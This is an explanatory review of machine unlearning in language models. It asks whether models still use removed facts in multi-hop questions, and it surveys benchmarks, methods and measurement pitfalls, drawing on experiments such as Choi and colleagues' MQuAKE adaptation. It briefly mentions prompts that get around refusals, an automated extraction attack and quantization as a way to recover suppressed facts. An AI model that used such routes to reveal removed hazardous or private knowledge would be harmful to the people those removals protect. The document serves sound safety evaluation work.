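# Whether language models still use unlearned facts in multi-hop questions and other reasoning

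## Unlearning, facts and chains of facts

Machine unlearning changes a trained language model so that it behaves as if it lacked chosen facts or data, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers develop it for cases where a model has learned something from its training text that it should not reveal. The obvious test is to ask the model for the removed fact and see whether it still answers correctly.

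An example from *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how that check can mislead. A model has been trained to forget the novelist Stephen King. When a user asks who wrote *The Shining*, the model outputs "I do not know the answer." When the user asks for the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, it outputs "Stephen King". The exchange is an illustration, but the paper also measures the pattern across twelve unlearning methods. The example does not show how the model produced King's name. The model may still store and use the fact that King wrote *The Shining*, or it may have inferred that fact from other stored information. It may also have simply learned that the names Torrance and King go together, in which case answering the question never required the removed fact.

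### Why developers remove facts

The best-known reason for unlearning is privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and California has a similar law. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, interpret these laws as covering data embedded in a trained model as well as data in a database. Another reason is copyright. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, cite lawsuits against GitHub and OpenAI over protected material in training data.

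Some facts are also dangerous in themselves. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks from models before the public can use them. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it even when such a prompt works.

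How thorough unlearning must be depends on which of these reasons applies. A publisher who objects to copying may be satisfied once the model can no longer reproduce the text. Hazardous knowledge requires more thorough unlearning, because a model that cannot recite a laboratory step but still relies on it when troubleshooting an experiment is almost as dangerous as before.

### The forget set, the retain set and the reference model

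The forget set is the part of the training data, or the list of facts, that the developer wants the model to forget. The retain set is what the model should keep, which in principle is all the rest of the training data but in practice is usually a sample of it. Lee and colleagues use whole news articles and novels as the forget set, while Choi and colleagues use single facts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, use everything the model learned about certain people. They call this entity-level unlearning, as opposed to instance-level unlearning, which removes only the answer to one question. The difference matters for indirect questions because forgetting Stephen King as an entity includes forgetting his marriage and birthplace as well as his books, while a model that forgets one fact about him can still reason from the others.

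Unlearning is usually judged against a retrained reference model, which is the model the developer would have obtained by training from the start without the forget set. Shah and colleagues say the unlearned model's outputs should be statistically indistinguishable from the reference model's on the forget set and stay close to the original model's on everything else. Whether the reference model is the right standard for indirect questions is disputed, since a model that never saw a fact may still be able to infer it.

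Retraining, which researchers call exact unlearning, would meet the standard exactly but costs too much to repeat for every request. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people whose erasure requests arrive 31 days apart. If the developer has 30 days to meet each request, it cannot wait to handle both in one retraining, so the second removal has to start from a model that the first has already altered. Researchers are therefore interested in approximate methods, which adjust the existing model cheaply.

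Experimenters can create a reference model for comparison by teaching the material themselves. Lee and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model that Meta released before the BBC articles in their test were published. They trained one copy on all the articles and another, the reference copy, on the retain set only. On questions about the forget set, the copy trained on everything scored 63.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, and the reference copy scored 33.1. The reference copy had never seen the forget-set articles, so its score presumably came from guessable answers and common wording. By this standard, a score of zero after unlearning is too low, because it falls below the score of a model that never read those articles.

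The comparison with a reference model cannot be made for famous people. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 celebrities as targets and supplies no forget set of texts, because the training data of most open models is not public and a model may have learned one fact from many documents. Without a forget set, nobody can train the matching reference model. Maini and colleagues doubt that celebrities are the right targets. They expect people to invoke the right to be forgotten mainly over documents that are rare in the training data, and they ask what it would mean for a model to forget a president.

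### How the methods work

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training, which adjusts a model's weights to make the next word of a text more probable. It instead makes the words of the forget set less probable, and its objective doesn't define a stopping point.

**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** also lowers the probability of the forget set, but measures it against the original model. For a text x, its loss is

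−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p_new(x) / p_original(x))),

where p is the probability that each model gives to x, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how far the new model may drift. Once p_new has fallen well below p_original the loss is close to zero, so the push fades where gradient ascent would keep going.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains a model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. For unlearning, Shah and colleagues and Choi and colleagues make "I don't know" the preferred answer and the true answer the one to avoid. Papers use the DPO label inconsistently. Jin and colleagues make fabricated facts the preferred answers, and call plain training on refusals "rejection tuning". Maini and colleagues found the original DPO objective unstable and trained on refusals directly.

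To unlearn with **task vectors**, the developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it has overlearned the material, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Training pushes the activations in a few layers away from their usual values on text from the forget set, while a second term keeps them where they were on text from the retain set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the push as a controlled perturbation. The name RMU comes from the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. Another version of the paper describes a related method, CUT, which finds the direction of the push by comparing the activations for "You are a novice at" some topic with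 those for "You are an expert at" it. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes as a drawback of RMU that model weights are not readable, so nobody can inspect them to see what the method changed.

**Training on the retain set** can supplement these methods. One part of the objective lowers the probability the model assigns to the forget set, while another trains the model in the ordinary way on material it should keep. A variant requires only that the model's word probabilities on retained text stay close to those of the original model.

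Adding training on the retain set greatly changes the results. In the news test of Lee and colleagues, gradient ascent and NPO alone wrecked the model, reducing its scores on both the forget set and the retain set to zero. With the added training, gradient ascent scored 31.0 on the forget set, close to the reference model's 33.1, but only 27.3 on the retain set, where the reference model scored 55.0. NPO with the same training kept more (40.5 on the retain set) but forgot much less (54.6 on the forget set). How good a method looks at forgetting can therefore depend on how strongly the developer applied it, and this also affects any comparison of indirect use between methods.

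The multi-hop experiments also include two other methods. Unlearning via logit difference (ULD) trains an assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its word scores from the main model's. In-context unlearning only adds a prompt instructing the model to respond as if the target were unknown. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge can return as soon as the prompt is removed.

### Hops and bridge entities

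Researchers write a fact as a (subject, relation, object) triple, such as (Tesla, chief executive, Elon Musk), an example from Choi and colleagues. A model counts as knowing the fact if it can produce the object given the subject and relation, so the direct question is "Who is the chief executive of Tesla?"

Facts join into a chain when the object of one is the subject of the next:

(Tesla, chief executive, **Elon Musk**) → (**Elon Musk**, place of birth, Pretoria)

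The question "What is the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive?" comes from this chain. Each fact in the chain is one hop, and a question that joins two or more is a multi-hop question. Musk is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but is named in neither the question nor the answer. Suppose he has asked a developer to remove his personal data, and the model no longer names him as Tesla's chief executive. If it still answers "Pretoria", it may have used the removed fact.

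The Jack Torrance question has the same form, but the forgotten person is at the end of the chain, which runs from (Jack Torrance, protagonist of, *The Shining*) to (*The Shining*, author, Stephen King). The book is the bridge and King is the answer, so a correct reply reveals the name the developer wanted removed. Shah and colleagues also extend the chain by one hop and ask who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. King then becomes a bridge, and the answer is Tabitha King. A removed fact can therefore be at the start, middle or end of a chain, and it is not obvious that unlearning should affect all these positions equally. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about how many hops a removal should reach.

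### What the usual benchmarks ask

Most published results on forgetting come from a few benchmarks whose questions are largely direct. TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for the field, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Experimenters train a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. GPT-4 wrote the pairs, and Maini and colleagues instructed it to put the author's full name in the question. This makes the questions clear, but they hardly ever identify an author indirectly.

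TOFU's scoring is more searching than its questions. Part of it uses ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording turns up, in order, in the model's output. But a model may stop producing an answer and still rate it more probable than the alternatives. Maini and colleagues therefore compute a truth ratio:

average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded correct answer,

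with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that knows the fact gives a low ratio. They collect the ratios for the whole forget set, do the same for a reference model, and apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates how likely two sets of numbers this different would be if they came from one source. A high p-value means that the test cannot tell the unlearned model from the reference. On the smallest forget set, none of their four baseline methods reached even 0.05. The rewording applies to the answers, however, and the questions stay as they were.

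MUSE, the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, covers the Harry Potter books and BBC news. One test gives the model the opening of a passage and compares its continuation with the original. Another asks questions that GPT-4 wrote from excerpts. Both are scored by ROUGE. A third test checks for evidence that the forget set was in the training data, by comparing the probability the model assigns to those texts with the probability it assigns to similar texts it was not trained on. An unlearned model can fail this test in either direction, because an abnormally low probability also suggests that the texts were removed. The remaining criteria, which concern the developer, are whether the model keeps its other knowledge and whether it still works after large or repeated removals.

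WMDP uses four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, with 3,668 in the conference version and 4,157 in the other version. If a model has forgotten the material, its accuracy should fall towards 25 percent, the level expected from guessing, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, should hold. After unlearning with CUT, the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions but only from 58.5 to 57.0 on MMLU. Li and colleagues also searched the model's activations for traces of the answers and found little. They ran an automated attack on a larger model, which failed to extract the knowledge but covered only two prompts. They say that WMDP measures whether a model has the knowledge and does not test whether it can combine the pieces into the steps of making a weapon.

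RWKU has the widest range of question forms. Of its 13,131 test items, 3,268 are sentences with a blank to fill, 2,879 are ordinary questions, and the other 6,984 are adversarial. Some adversarial items surround the question with instructions or role play, some use synonyms or aliases, and some are in French, German or Spanish. The form matters a great deal. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 to refuse questions about a target, its score on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

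RWKU also tests whether unlearning damages related knowledge. In its example, a model that has forgotten Stephen King should no longer know who wrote *The Shining*, but should still know which actor plays Jack Torrance in the film. Among the adversarial items, reverse queries, which describe the target and ask for the name, come closest to testing indirect use, but they can still require only a single fact. Shah and colleagues compared these four benchmarks and an older one about Harry Potter, and found no multi-hop questions in any of them. To test chains of facts, they had to generate questions from what each model could state before unlearning. Choi and colleagues adapted MQuAKE, a question set built to test whether changing a fact also changes a model's answers to questions that depend on it.

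## Stating a fact and using it

A model's stated recall is the share of removed facts that it still states correctly when asked directly. A model may also use a removed fact, without stating it, to reach another answer. This is called indirect use. It could happen because the weights still hold the fact in some usable form (residual knowledge) or because the model works the fact out from others that it kept (reconstruction).

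An experimenter can observe only stated recall directly in a model's answers. Indirect use, residual knowledge and reconstruction concern how the model reached an answer, so a correct answer, such as "Pretoria" to the question about Tesla's chief executive, is not enough to establish any of them.

### Where the removed fact stands

How much a correct answer reveals about a removed fact depends on the fact's role in the question. The fact may be a premise needed to reach the answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that fails to give Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent of his country. If the model reasons as intended, the answer "North America" depends on the nationality but doesn't reveal it. This may not matter much to someone who wanted the nationality removed for privacy. It is the main worry with hazardous knowledge,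 because the user wants the result and doesn't need to hear the premise.

The removed fact may instead supply the final answer to a question that refers to its subject by description, as in the question about Jack Torrance. A correct answer is then a leak however the model reached it, even if it never used the fact that King wrote *The Shining*.

Finally, other facts may imply the removed fact. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Clara is Anna's grandmother, but the model keeps the facts that Beth is Anna's mother and Clara is Beth's. The model can then answer even the direct question by deduction, even if the stored fact is completely gone. Qian and colleagues use the term "deep unlearning" for work that tries to prevent such deductions. Here, stated recall can overestimate what the weights hold, whereas most researchers worry that it underestimates it.

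### The argument that stated recall understates what remains

Reports of leaks through multi-hop questions rely, more or less openly, on an argument with four steps:

1. The model fails the direct question about a removed fact.
2. It correctly answers another question that depends on that fact.
3. No model can reliably answer that other question without the fact.
4. So the fact is still available to the model, and the model uses it.

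The conclusion follows if the first three claims are true. The word "reliably" matters because any model can guess correctly once. "Available" covers both residual knowledge and reconstruction, so even a sound version of the argument does not show that the weights still hold the fact. A model that fails the indirect question may also still hold the fact, since models often fail to combine two facts that they can state separately.

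Published experiments can fall short on each of the first three claims.

### Whether the model failed the direct question

In some experiments, the model can still state most of the facts it was meant to unlearn. Choi and colleagues mainly count a fact as known if the correct object ranks first among the model's predictions. After gradient ascent with added training on the retain set, 66.8 percent of the removed facts still counted as known for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, down from 99.2 percent. When such a model answers a multi-hop question, it may simply be using a fact it can still state. Choi and colleagues kept the unlearning weak on purpose, to protect the model's other knowledge. They could use a stronger setting on Phi 3.5 Mini, where the same method reduced the share from 89.1 to 34.9 percent.

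Broken output causes the opposite problem. Without the added training, all three methods in this experiment severely damaged both models. Llama's written answers about removed facts scored between 0.0 and 0.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, but its answers about retained facts scored no higher than 0.9. If a model fails every question, its failure on a direct question about a removed fact isn't evidence that the fact was removed. Partial damage is harder to spot, because a model may garble its answers to one form of question but not another. Experimenters can check for this by asking about retained facts in the same wording.

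A model may also fail the direct question because it refuses to answer, as some unlearning methods train it to do. If it refuses "Who wrote *The Shining*?" but does not refuse the question about Jack Torrance, the experiment has measured how widely the refusals generalized. The fact may well have survived, since training a model to refuse one form of question does little to remove the fact.

One way to test whether a model still knows facts it refuses to discuss is to forbid it to refuse. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) used a method of unlearning facts about people that left Llama 3.1 refusing 92.7 percent of open questions about them. They then asked the model whether statements about the same people were true, and told it to answer only yes or no. It said yes to 77.6 percent of the true statements, but also to 58 percent of one group of false statements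 and 66 percent of another. The difference of 12 to 20 points may mean that the refusals hid a little knowledge, but the test included only 23 true statements, which is too few to tell.

### Whether the indirect answer was correct

In the same experiment, Sun and colleagues tested another model, which they had trained on false information about the targets. It said yes to every statement about them, whether true or false. Scoring it only on the true statements would have made it look as if it had forgotten nothing.

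Scores based on word overlap have a similar weakness. Asked where the Renaissance writer Benedetto Varchi was born, this second model answered that he "was born in New York City, New York, USA." The answer is wrong, but it repeats words from the question that also occur in the reference answer, which raises its ROUGE-L recall. Across all the open questions, the misinformed model scored 21.0 and the refusing model 10.7. Sun and colleagues attribute at least part of that gap to accidental overlap. The same effect can distort a comparison of direct and indirect questions if the model refuses one kind and gives wrong answers to the other.

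A model that ranks the correct object first may still fail to write the correct answer. Before any unlearning, Llama ranked the correct object first among its predictions for 98.1 percent of Choi and colleagues' multi-hop questions, but its written answers scored 29.2 for overlap. Some of the gap may come from phrasing. Ranking can be a useful sign of leftover knowledge, but it is poor evidence that a user who asks the question will get the answer.

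### Whether the question needs the fact

The third claim, that nobody could answer the indirect question without the fact, is the hardest to establish. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, and many texts mention her together with the United States, so a model could answer correctly without knowing her birth year. It would then still answer correctly after the birth year was removed, and an experimenter might mistake this for a leak.

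Such shortcuts are common in real-world questions. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) review earlier work on models that answer two-hop questions without writing out their reasoning, and conclude that memorized answers explain most, but not all, of their success. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models reason in multiple steps, describes "shortcut neurons" that link the first entity in a chain directly to the last. It also reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed direct shortcuts.

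Some questions have so few possible answers that a model can often guess correctly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes a two-hop test about the birth years of three people, where a guess is right 33.3 percent of the time. The experimenters chose three people because with two, a guess would have been right 50 percent of the time. Questions about continents also have few possible answers, and some are more likely than others. If most of the people in a test come from European countries, a model that always answers "Europe" will do well.

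Many countries also share one continent, so a model can get the country wrong and the continent right. In one example, Choi and colleagues asked for the continent of the country that the rugby club Castres Olympique comes from. The original Llama model placed the French club in the United Kingdom and correctly answered "Europe". After unlearning, the model named France and then answered "Europe". A scorer who checks only the continent would give both answers the same mark, but only the second is evidence that the model had the right country.

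The wording of a question can also give the answer away. One question that Qian and colleagues built asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. The removed fact is that he was a citizen of France. They deliberately left the country's name out of the question, but his own name still suggests France, or at least Europe. They ran two automated checks on each question. In the first, a language model split the question into single-hop questions, and they discarded it if the parts did not match the intended facts. In the second, another model judged whether the question had exactly one correct answer. These checks establish that the question has the right logical form, but they don't test whether a model that lacks the fact would answer it incorrectly.

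Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested this for questions that come with the passages containing the needed facts. When a model answered correctly with all the passages, they deleted the evidence for one hop at a time and asked again. Their Behavioral Necessity Rate is the share of these deletions that make the answer wrong, averaged over the questions the model first got right. On three standard sets of multi-hop questions, three recent models averaged between 16.6 and 27.4 percent. In roughly three-quarters or more of the trials, the model still answered correctly without a fact that the question was meant to require. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text made almost no difference to accuracy, so the failures came from the missing evidence.

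These figures do not carry over directly to unlearning. When Tao and colleagues delete a passage, the model may still recall the missing fact from its weights, and unlearning is meant to prevent that recall. The share of answers that survive a deletion therefore includes both answers reached by shortcuts and answers that use recalled facts. The audit also left out MQuAKE, from which Choi and colleagues and Qian and colleagues drew questions, so we can't infer from it how many of those questions have shortcuts. Still, the audit shows that a well-formed chain of facts is a weak guarantee that answering the question requires every step.

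Tao and colleagues made better questions by rebuilding 790 from one of the sets, replacing real names with invented ones and adding complete rival chains that led to wrong answers. The average rate rose from 27.4 to 94.4 percent, and the models still answered 68.5 to 83.5 percent of the questions correctly with all the evidence present. About two-thirds of the wrong answers were endpoints of the rival chains, which suggests that the models were following chains but sometimes took the wrong one.

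Reconstruction also gets around the third claim, when the question needs the fact and the model uses it but has rebuilt it from other facts it kept. A model that no longer stores who runs Tesla might still store that Musk announced the company's results every quarter. Whether this counts as failed unlearning depends on what the developer promised to remove. It does not prove that the original fact survived in the weights.

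### Counting paired questions

An experimenter can address some of these objections by pairing a direct question about each removed fact with an indirect question that depends on it. The experimenter then counts the facts for which the model fails the direct question but answers the indirect one correctly. This handles cases where unlearning only partly reduced recall, because the count excludes facts that the model can still state.

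Comparisons of overall accuracy don't necessarily test the same facts in single-hop and two-hop questions. Shah and colleagues report an average accuracy after unlearning of 20.1 percent on single-hop questions and 27.0 percent on two-hop questions. But they sampled about 100 questions of each kind at random from what the model knew, so the two-hop questions may have relied on facts that were easier to keep. They also used only questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. This sensibly removes questions that were always too hard, but it doesn't exclude questions that can be answered by a shortcut. It may even favour them, because the model is more likely to have answered them correctly.

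When a paper does pair its questions but publishes only the totals, a reader can still work out limits. Let a be the share of direct questions that the model answers, b the share of indirect questions, and c the share of facts for which it answers both. The share that it answers indirectly without stated recall is

b − c.

The overlap c can't be larger than a, since it counts only facts whose direct question the model answered. So the share is at least b − a. The overlap can't be negative either, so the share is at most b. (When a and b together exceed 1 some overlap is unavoidable, and the upper limit falls to 1 − a.)

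Suppose an experimenter teaches a model 100 invented facts and then unlearns them. Afterwards the model answers 20 of the direct questions and 35 of the indirect ones. The totals fit either of these extremes, and anything in between:

| Number of facts | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers both questions | 20 | 0 |
| Model answers the indirect question only | 15 | 35 |
| Model answers the direct question only | 0 | 20 |
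| Model answers neither | 65 | 45 |

The model therefore answered the indirect question correctly for between 15 and 35 facts that it failed to state. Records that pair the direct and indirect results for each fact would give the exact number, so they are worth publishing. If a model answers fewer indirect questions than direct ones correctly, the lower limit is zero, but there may still be many such facts. For example, a model that answers 40 direct questions and 35 indirect ones correctly might get all 35 from facts that it cannot state.

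Qian and colleagues score forgetting by dividing a model's accuracy after unlearning by its accuracy before and subtracting the result from 1. After negative preference optimization, Llama 3.1 had a forgetting score of 71.9 percent on direct questions and 60.6 percent on chains of facts, so it forgot less on the chains. After gradient ascent it forgot more on the chains, with scores of 72.0 percent on direct questions and 82.8 percent on chains. These relative scores are useful for comparing question types that began at different levels of accuracy, but they can't be used to calculate how many facts the model used without stating them. That calculation requires the accuracies themselves and a record of which direct questions go with which chains.

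### Control models and shortcut filters

Pairing does not show that answering the indirect questions required the removed facts. To check this, the experimenter can put the same questions to a reference model retrained on everything except the forget set. Suppose that in the invented example the reference model correctly answers 10 of the 100 indirect questions. It was not trained on the facts, so at least those 10 questions can be answered without them.

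The estimate then falls from 15–35 to 5–25, assuming that the unlearned model's 35 correct answers include the 10 that the reference model got right. The other 25 are answers that the reference model got wrong. If all 20 facts that the unlearned model can still state are among these 25, only 5 are left as evidence that it uses facts it can't state, and if none of them are, all 25 count.

If the reference model was guessing, its 10 correct answers would fall on different questions each time, and the calculation changes slightly. Let k be the number of removed facts that the unlearned model uses, and suppose it guesses the rest with a one-in-ten chance of success. Then k + 0.1 × (100 − k) = 35, so k is about 28. The model can state 20 of the removed facts, so it uses at least 8 that it cannot state. Neither lower limit is firm with so few items, since a score of 35 out of 100 has a standard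 error of almost 5. The example gives good evidence that the model uses removed facts indirectly, but rather weak evidence that it uses facts it cannot state.

Comparing against a reference model addresses most of the objections at once. The reference model has access to the same shortcuts, clues in the wording and narrow range of answers. It also kept the facts from which a removed one might be reconstructed, so subtracting its score removes the effect of reconstruction as well as shortcuts. This comparison suits experimenters who want to know what the weights still hold. Those who count reconstruction itself as a leak need a second control, trained without the supporting facts, to see how much those facts contribute. The reference model should also be tested on the direct questions, because some of those may be guessable too.

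Nobody has a matching reference model for facts about famous people, so experimenters have to filter the questions instead. They can search training text for documents that mention both the first entity in the chain and the answer, and discard any question that has such a document. Balesni and colleagues point out that filtering documents is difficult at the scale of a pretraining corpus. The search also misses looser associations, such as a name that sounds French.

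Balesni and colleagues avoided the search by inventing the facts. They made up 693 chains in which a character has a spouse and the spouse has a birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. No pretraining document could connect Russ with Showing. They trained models on both the single facts and the two-hop questions for 450 of the chains, to teach them to join facts. For the other 243, they taught only the single facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test. A model that scores well above chance on those questions must have joined the two facts.

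This design has a drawback for testing unlearning. When both facts were invented, the models could state each one, but without written reasoning they stayed at chance on the two-hop questions. An experimenter who unlearned one of the facts and then asked the two-hop question would find no leak, even if the weights still held the fact. Balesni and colleagues call results like this spurious failures, and warn against them as firmly as against spurious successes from shortcuts. The models often succeeded when only one of the facts was invented. For example, after learning that Python is the favourite programming language of a character named Kevin, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

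This mixed design would suit an unlearning test. The experimenter would teach the model the invented fact about Kevin, confirm that it answers the two-hop question, make the model unlearn the fact and ask again. The model would have no earlier text about Kevin to draw on, and a reference copy that never learned about him would be easy to make. Kevin's favourite language would have to come from a long list, because a model asked to name the creator of a programming language has only a few likely candidates and could guess correctly.

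It also helps to test each hop separately. A model may fail an indirect question because unlearning damaged a fact it was supposed to keep, such as Musk's birthplace in the Tesla example. *Omanic* (2026) supplies 967 four-hop questions, each with its four single-hop questions and their answers, so a tester can see which hop the model gets wrong. The same layout would help distinguish the successful removal of a fact from the accidental loss of another, though the set was not made for unlearning.

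### Suppression, obfuscation and removal

The meaning of a correct indirect answer also depends on what the unlearning method did to the fact. Suppression leaves the fact in the weights but stops the model from stating it, for instance by training it to refuse. Obfuscation adds false or irrelevant associations that compete with the true one. Removal erases the information from the weights. An indirect question may still elicit the fact after suppression or obfuscation, because the original association remains. After removal, a correct indirect answer has to come from a shortcut, a guess or reconstruction.

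*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) gives removal a strict definition. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. Now imagine that it had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removed the information, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Formally, for an answer Y, trained weights θ and an unlearning process U,

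I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A model that refuses the question but whose weights still depend on the year does not meet this definition. A retrained reference model might not meet it either, if the texts it kept would also have been different in a world where the answer was 1949.

Sun and colleagues instead define unlearning by the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, or how widely the model spreads probability over the possible answers. After unlearning, the entropy should match that of a model trained without the fact, and the most probable response should be a refusal. They argue that obfuscation fails this standard because it moves probability from the true answer to a limited number of false ones, leaving the model too certain. A question that rules out the false answers may then bring back the true one.

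They tested this on Llama 3.1 with ten people, unlearned two at a time. Their example of obfuscation was WHP+, which trains the model on passages that a teacher model wrote about other people, with the target's name inserted. Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model on multiple-choice questions about the target until it gives every option the same probability, which doesn't require knowing the correct option. For both methods, they used training or evaluation on other people to check that unlearning did not damage the model's knowledge of them.

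| Test, in percent except for overlap | Original model | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions: refused | 0.0 | 9.2 | 92.7 |
| Open questions: overlap with correct answer | 53.0 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| Five options: correct | 74.3 | 36.7 | 18.9 |

Random guessing among five options is right 20 percent of the time, so the WHP+ model clearly kept some information that the open questions had not revealed. The averages combine very different results for different people. For one pair, the WHP+ model chose the correct option 71.8 percent of the time, compared with 48.7 percent for the original model. The obfuscation had made the true answer easier to pick out, perhaps because the false passages did not supply a plausible alternative.

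DF-MCQ scored almost exactly at the level of guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and its entropy reached the maximum for five options. Sun and colleagues conclude that it removes the knowledge. The multiple-choice result supports this only weakly, because the method trains the model to spread its probability evenly on questions of that form. The high refusal rate on open questions is better evidence that the effect extends further. But every test question names the person and is about a single fact, and none requires the model to use a removed fact to work out something else. A model could pass all of these tests by learning to be uncertain whenever the name appears. Questions that identify the person only by description would test for that. The method also lowered multiple-choice accuracy on other things in the same Wikipedia articles from 76.7 to 63.2 percent, compared with 73.1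 percent after WHP+.

Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between the categories. They say that obfuscation with unlimited false examples would end in removal, because dropping the true association would be easier than memorizing every false one. They class negative preference optimization as obfuscation even though its loss only lowers the probability of the removed text and supplies no false answers to replace it. Which outputs become more likely instead depends on the model.

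Tests that restore a fact without supplying new information can also provide evidence that it is still in the weights. Qian and colleagues' tests include quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits. Unlearning that aims to keep the rest of the model intact often changes the weights very little, and rounding can wipe out changes smaller than its step size, leaving the same model that rounding the original would produce. If the rounded model correctly answers a direct question that the unlearned model failed, such as who wrote *The Shining*, the unlearning method had only suppressed or obscured the fact, because rounding cannot supply the answer.

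## Multi-hop questions that depend on a removed fact

Choi and colleagues believe they were the first to test whether a model that has unlearned a fact can still answer multi-hop questions that depend on it. They used the MQuAKE dataset because it has chains of facts, with a question for each link and another for the whole chain. MQuAKE was built to test knowledge editing, or changing facts in a trained model, so it also includes replacement facts.

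### Turning an editing test into an unlearning test

Choi and colleagues dropped the replacement facts and kept the originals, which come from the public database Wikidata. This gave them 10,460 single facts, from which they drew forget sets of 104, 523 and 1,046 facts (1, 5 and 10 percent). They never removed a fact that appeared in more than two multi-hop questions.

The model was expected to lose the answer to a multi-hop question if even one link was a removed fact. With the largest forget set, 1,036 questions had such a link. They averaged 2.3 hops, and most had just one removed link. That link could be anywhere in the chain, so the published scores combine questions where the removed fact is a premise with questions where it supplies the answer.

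Another 976 test questions relied only on kept facts. They are a control for any general damage to multi-hop answers.

The models were Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, and the smaller Phi 3.5 Mini. Choi and colleagues unlearned with gradient ascent, direct preference optimization (DPO) and negative preference optimization (NPO), with and without extra training on a sample of retained facts as large as the forget set. Only the versions with this extra training left a working model. They minimized

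α × forgetting loss + (1 − α) × retention loss,

with α at 0.1 for Llama and 0.4 for Phi, because Llama broke more easily. The unlearning used single facts only, and the multi-hop questions appeared for the first time in the test.

### How many answers survived

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the models ranked first, and that therefore count as extractable, for two of the combinations, with 523 facts removed and training on the retain set included:

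| | Direct, removed facts | Direct, kept facts | Multi-hop, with a removed link | Multi-hop, all links kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before unlearning | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Llama after NPO | 66.8 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 95.4 |
| Phi before unlearning | 89.1 | 87.7 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Phi after gradient ascent | 34.9 | 65.8 | 80.9 | 85.3 |

Llama lost about a third of the facts targeted for removal, but its score on the questions that depend on them fell by only 8 points. Phi lost more than half of the targeted facts, and its score on the dependent questions hardly changed. Choi and colleagues conclude that the methods remove single facts but that the effect doesn't extend to multi-hop questions.

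If each multi-hop question depended on a different removed fact, Llama would have answered at least 23.2 percent of the questions without stating the removed fact, and Phi at least 46.0 percent. These minimums are b − a.

These figures are only indicative, because one removed fact could appear in two multi-hop questions and another in none. Suppose each fact that a model could still state appeared in two questions. Llama could still state 66.8 percent of the facts, which would be enough to account for every multi-hop question it answered, so its minimum would drop to zero. Phi could still state 34.9 percent, which would account for at most 69.8 percent of the questions, assuming there were about as many questions as facts. That would still leave about 11 percent that Phi answered without being able to state the removed fact. The evidence from Phi is therefore stronger. Both minimums may include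 questions answered through shortcuts, which many of these questions may have.

The control questions suggest that unlearning had little specific effect on multi-hop questions that depend on a removed fact. After NPO, Llama scored 5.4 points lower on multi-hop questions with a removed link than on those without one. The equivalent gap for direct questions was 27.6 points. The two gaps should have been similar if the multi-hop questions needed the removed facts and the model could use those facts only when it could also state them.

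Removing more facts did not widen the gap between dependent and control questions. As the number of removed facts rose from 104 to 1,046, the score on dependent questions fell from 92.3 to 79.6 percent and the score on control questions fell from 96.7 to 84.1 percent. The gap stayed between 4 and 6 points at every forget set size. Choi and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that larger forget sets damaged the models' knowledge in general.

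One result casts some doubt on the measure. After DPO, Phi's score on questions with a removed link rose from 81.4 to 91.1 percent, though unlearning can't have taught it the removed facts. Its scores on the control questions rose too, and Choi and colleagues think Phi had probably had too little training on this kind of material. The extra training may have made it better at ranking plausible answers, which would hide some of the forgetting.

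### Ranking the answer first and writing it

The figures above come from rankings. Scoring the models' written answers for overlap with the correct ones gives different results. Even before unlearning, Llama scored 98.1 percent on ranking for the dependent questions but only 29.2 out of 100 on overlap.

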